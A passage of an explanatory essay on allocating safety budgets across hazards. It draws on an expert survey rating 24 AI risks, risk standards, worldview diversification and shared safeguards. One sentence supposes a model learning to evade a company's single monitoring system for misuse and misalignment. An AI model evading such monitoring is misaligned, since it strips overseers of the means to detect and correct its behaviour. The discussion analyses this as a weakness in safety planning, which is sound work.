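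For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They rated each risk once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they adopt "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards.

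| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

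The order within this group means little, because the averages differ by only 0.05 points and the intervals overlap. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the panel's average, but individual experts disagreed much more. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which is the estimate that matters most when deciding whether to put the worst case first.

On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards. This is alarming if they are right, but a few high estimates can raise an average. If nine experts in ten thought a catastrophe impossible and the tenth gave it a 50% chance, the average would be 5%. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier studies found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities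 than skilled general forecasters do. The threshold for a catastrophe is also low, since it includes a $100 billion loss, which is far less terrible than a million deaths.

The ranking is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. How much risk each extra dollar removes depends on how well a particular safeguard would work and what it would cost, and the study estimated neither. The falls in risk between the two scenarios give a hint, such as the fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics. But a risk that starts higher has further to fall, and experts may have had quite different safeguards in mind. Cost matters too, since a ten-point fall that costs $50 billion would be a worse use of money than a two-point fall that costs $1 billion.

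According to the survey, ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, advises organisations to divide effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example with hazards A and B, this would give A 14.3 units and B 5.7, which is almost exactly the best division. This works because spending is equally effective against both hazards. If spending hardly reduced A, with k at 0.001 instead of 0.1, dividing in proportion to harm would leave a loss of 121, while spending everything on B would leave 105. A, the larger hazard, should then get almost nothing until somebody found a better way to reduce it, though research into new methods might still be worth funding.

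Moderate errors in the estimates raise the total loss only slightly. Suppose a planner divides the money 14.6 to 5.4, believing that A's loss is 100. If it is really 50 or 200, the total loss will be only about 6% higher than under the best division. The excess rises to 46% if A's loss is really 1,000, and to 74% if it is really 10. Estimates for floods and fires may well be accurate to within a factor of two. For AI catastrophes, an error of a factor of ten is quite possible, so planners need rules that limit the damage from a bad estimate.

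### Four practical rules

The simplest protection against a bad estimate is to give every hazard a minimum share of the budget. Suppose planners think B's loss is only 5. The equal-margin rule then gives all 20 units to A and leaves a total loss of 18.5. Reserving 4 units for B raises the total to 23.5 if the estimate is right, but lowers it from 63.5 to 53.7 if B's loss is really 50. On these figures, the minimum is worth having if the chance that planners have underestimated B that badly is more than about one in three. The defence-in-depth condition in Regulatory Guide 1.174 rests on a similar idea.

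The main objection to minimums is that they depend on how people divide up the hazards. If each of the survey's 24 AI risks received at least 4% of a budget, only 4% would be left to allocate on the merits. The state minimums in the American preparedness grants had a similar effect. Groups that want money would also have a reason to get their concern listed as a separate hazard. Minimums work better when the list of hazards is short and each minimum is a small amount for monitoring and basic expertise that people could expand quickly.

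Grantmakers are uncertain about what matters as well as what works. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described its approach to this problem as worldview diversification. It divides its money among several moral and practical outlooks that it finds plausible, such as one that gives great weight to future generations and another that concentrates on people alive today. Within each share, staff look for the best projects by that outlook's standards. Without such a division, a funder with even slight confidence in the enormous numbers behind maxipok might feel obliged to spend everything on preventing extinction.

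The usual objection to this method is that it gives up expected value. If a funder believes that a dollar would do a thousand times more good in one share than in another, it should move the dollar. Supporters can reply that there is no common unit for comparing, say, the lives of possible future people with relief from suffering now, so the factor of a thousand isn't trustworthy. That reply seems reasonable when the outlooks differ about values, but it is much weaker when they differ about facts, because evidence can then show that one share deserves less. The method also doesn't specify how large each share should be.

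Measures that work against many hazards, like the all-hazards capabilities in the American grants, are less sensitive to errors about any one hazard. A shared measure is better than splitting the same money equally between two specialised ones if it is more than half as effective against each hazard as that hazard's own measure. If it is 60% as effective against both A and B, the best plan is to spend 14.9 units on it and 5.1 on A's own measure, which reduces the total loss from 46.5 to 40.9. Martin and Pindyck's method leads to the same conclusion. If η is 4, stopping bioterrorism is not worth a separate 3% of consumption, but a programme against nuclear terrorism that also stopped bioterrorism would provide that protection at no extra cost.

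A shared measure can fail against every hazard it covers at once. An AI company that relied on one monitoring system to catch both misuse and misalignment would be exposed to both if a model learned to evade it. Shared measures can also leave gaps, as the federal search teams found in New Orleans. It therefore makes sense to buy shared measures first and then check what each serious hazard still needs.

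The best division of a safety budget will change as planners learn more and as the cheapest measures run out. Planners can apply the equal-margin rule without a full model by asking each programme's staff, every year or two, what they would achieve with 5% more money and what they would lose with 5% less. If one programme's gain exceeds another's loss, planners move money from the second to the first. This requires only estimates of small changes, which staff usually know more about than total risk.

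Regular reallocation tends to favour hazards whose results are easy to see. A programme to prevent falls can reduce injuries noticeably within a year. A programme that halves the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000 raises the chance of twenty years without one only from 98% to 99%, so twenty safe years would be almost no evidence that it works. Planners who reward visible results would gradually move money away from the second programme, and could end up like the managers at Texas City who trusted their injury figures. They can reduce this bias by judging disaster prevention on near misses, inspections and exercises. Frequent changes also break up experienced teams, so it is safer to move a few per cent of the budget at a time, on a schedule, than to redivide it after each disaster.
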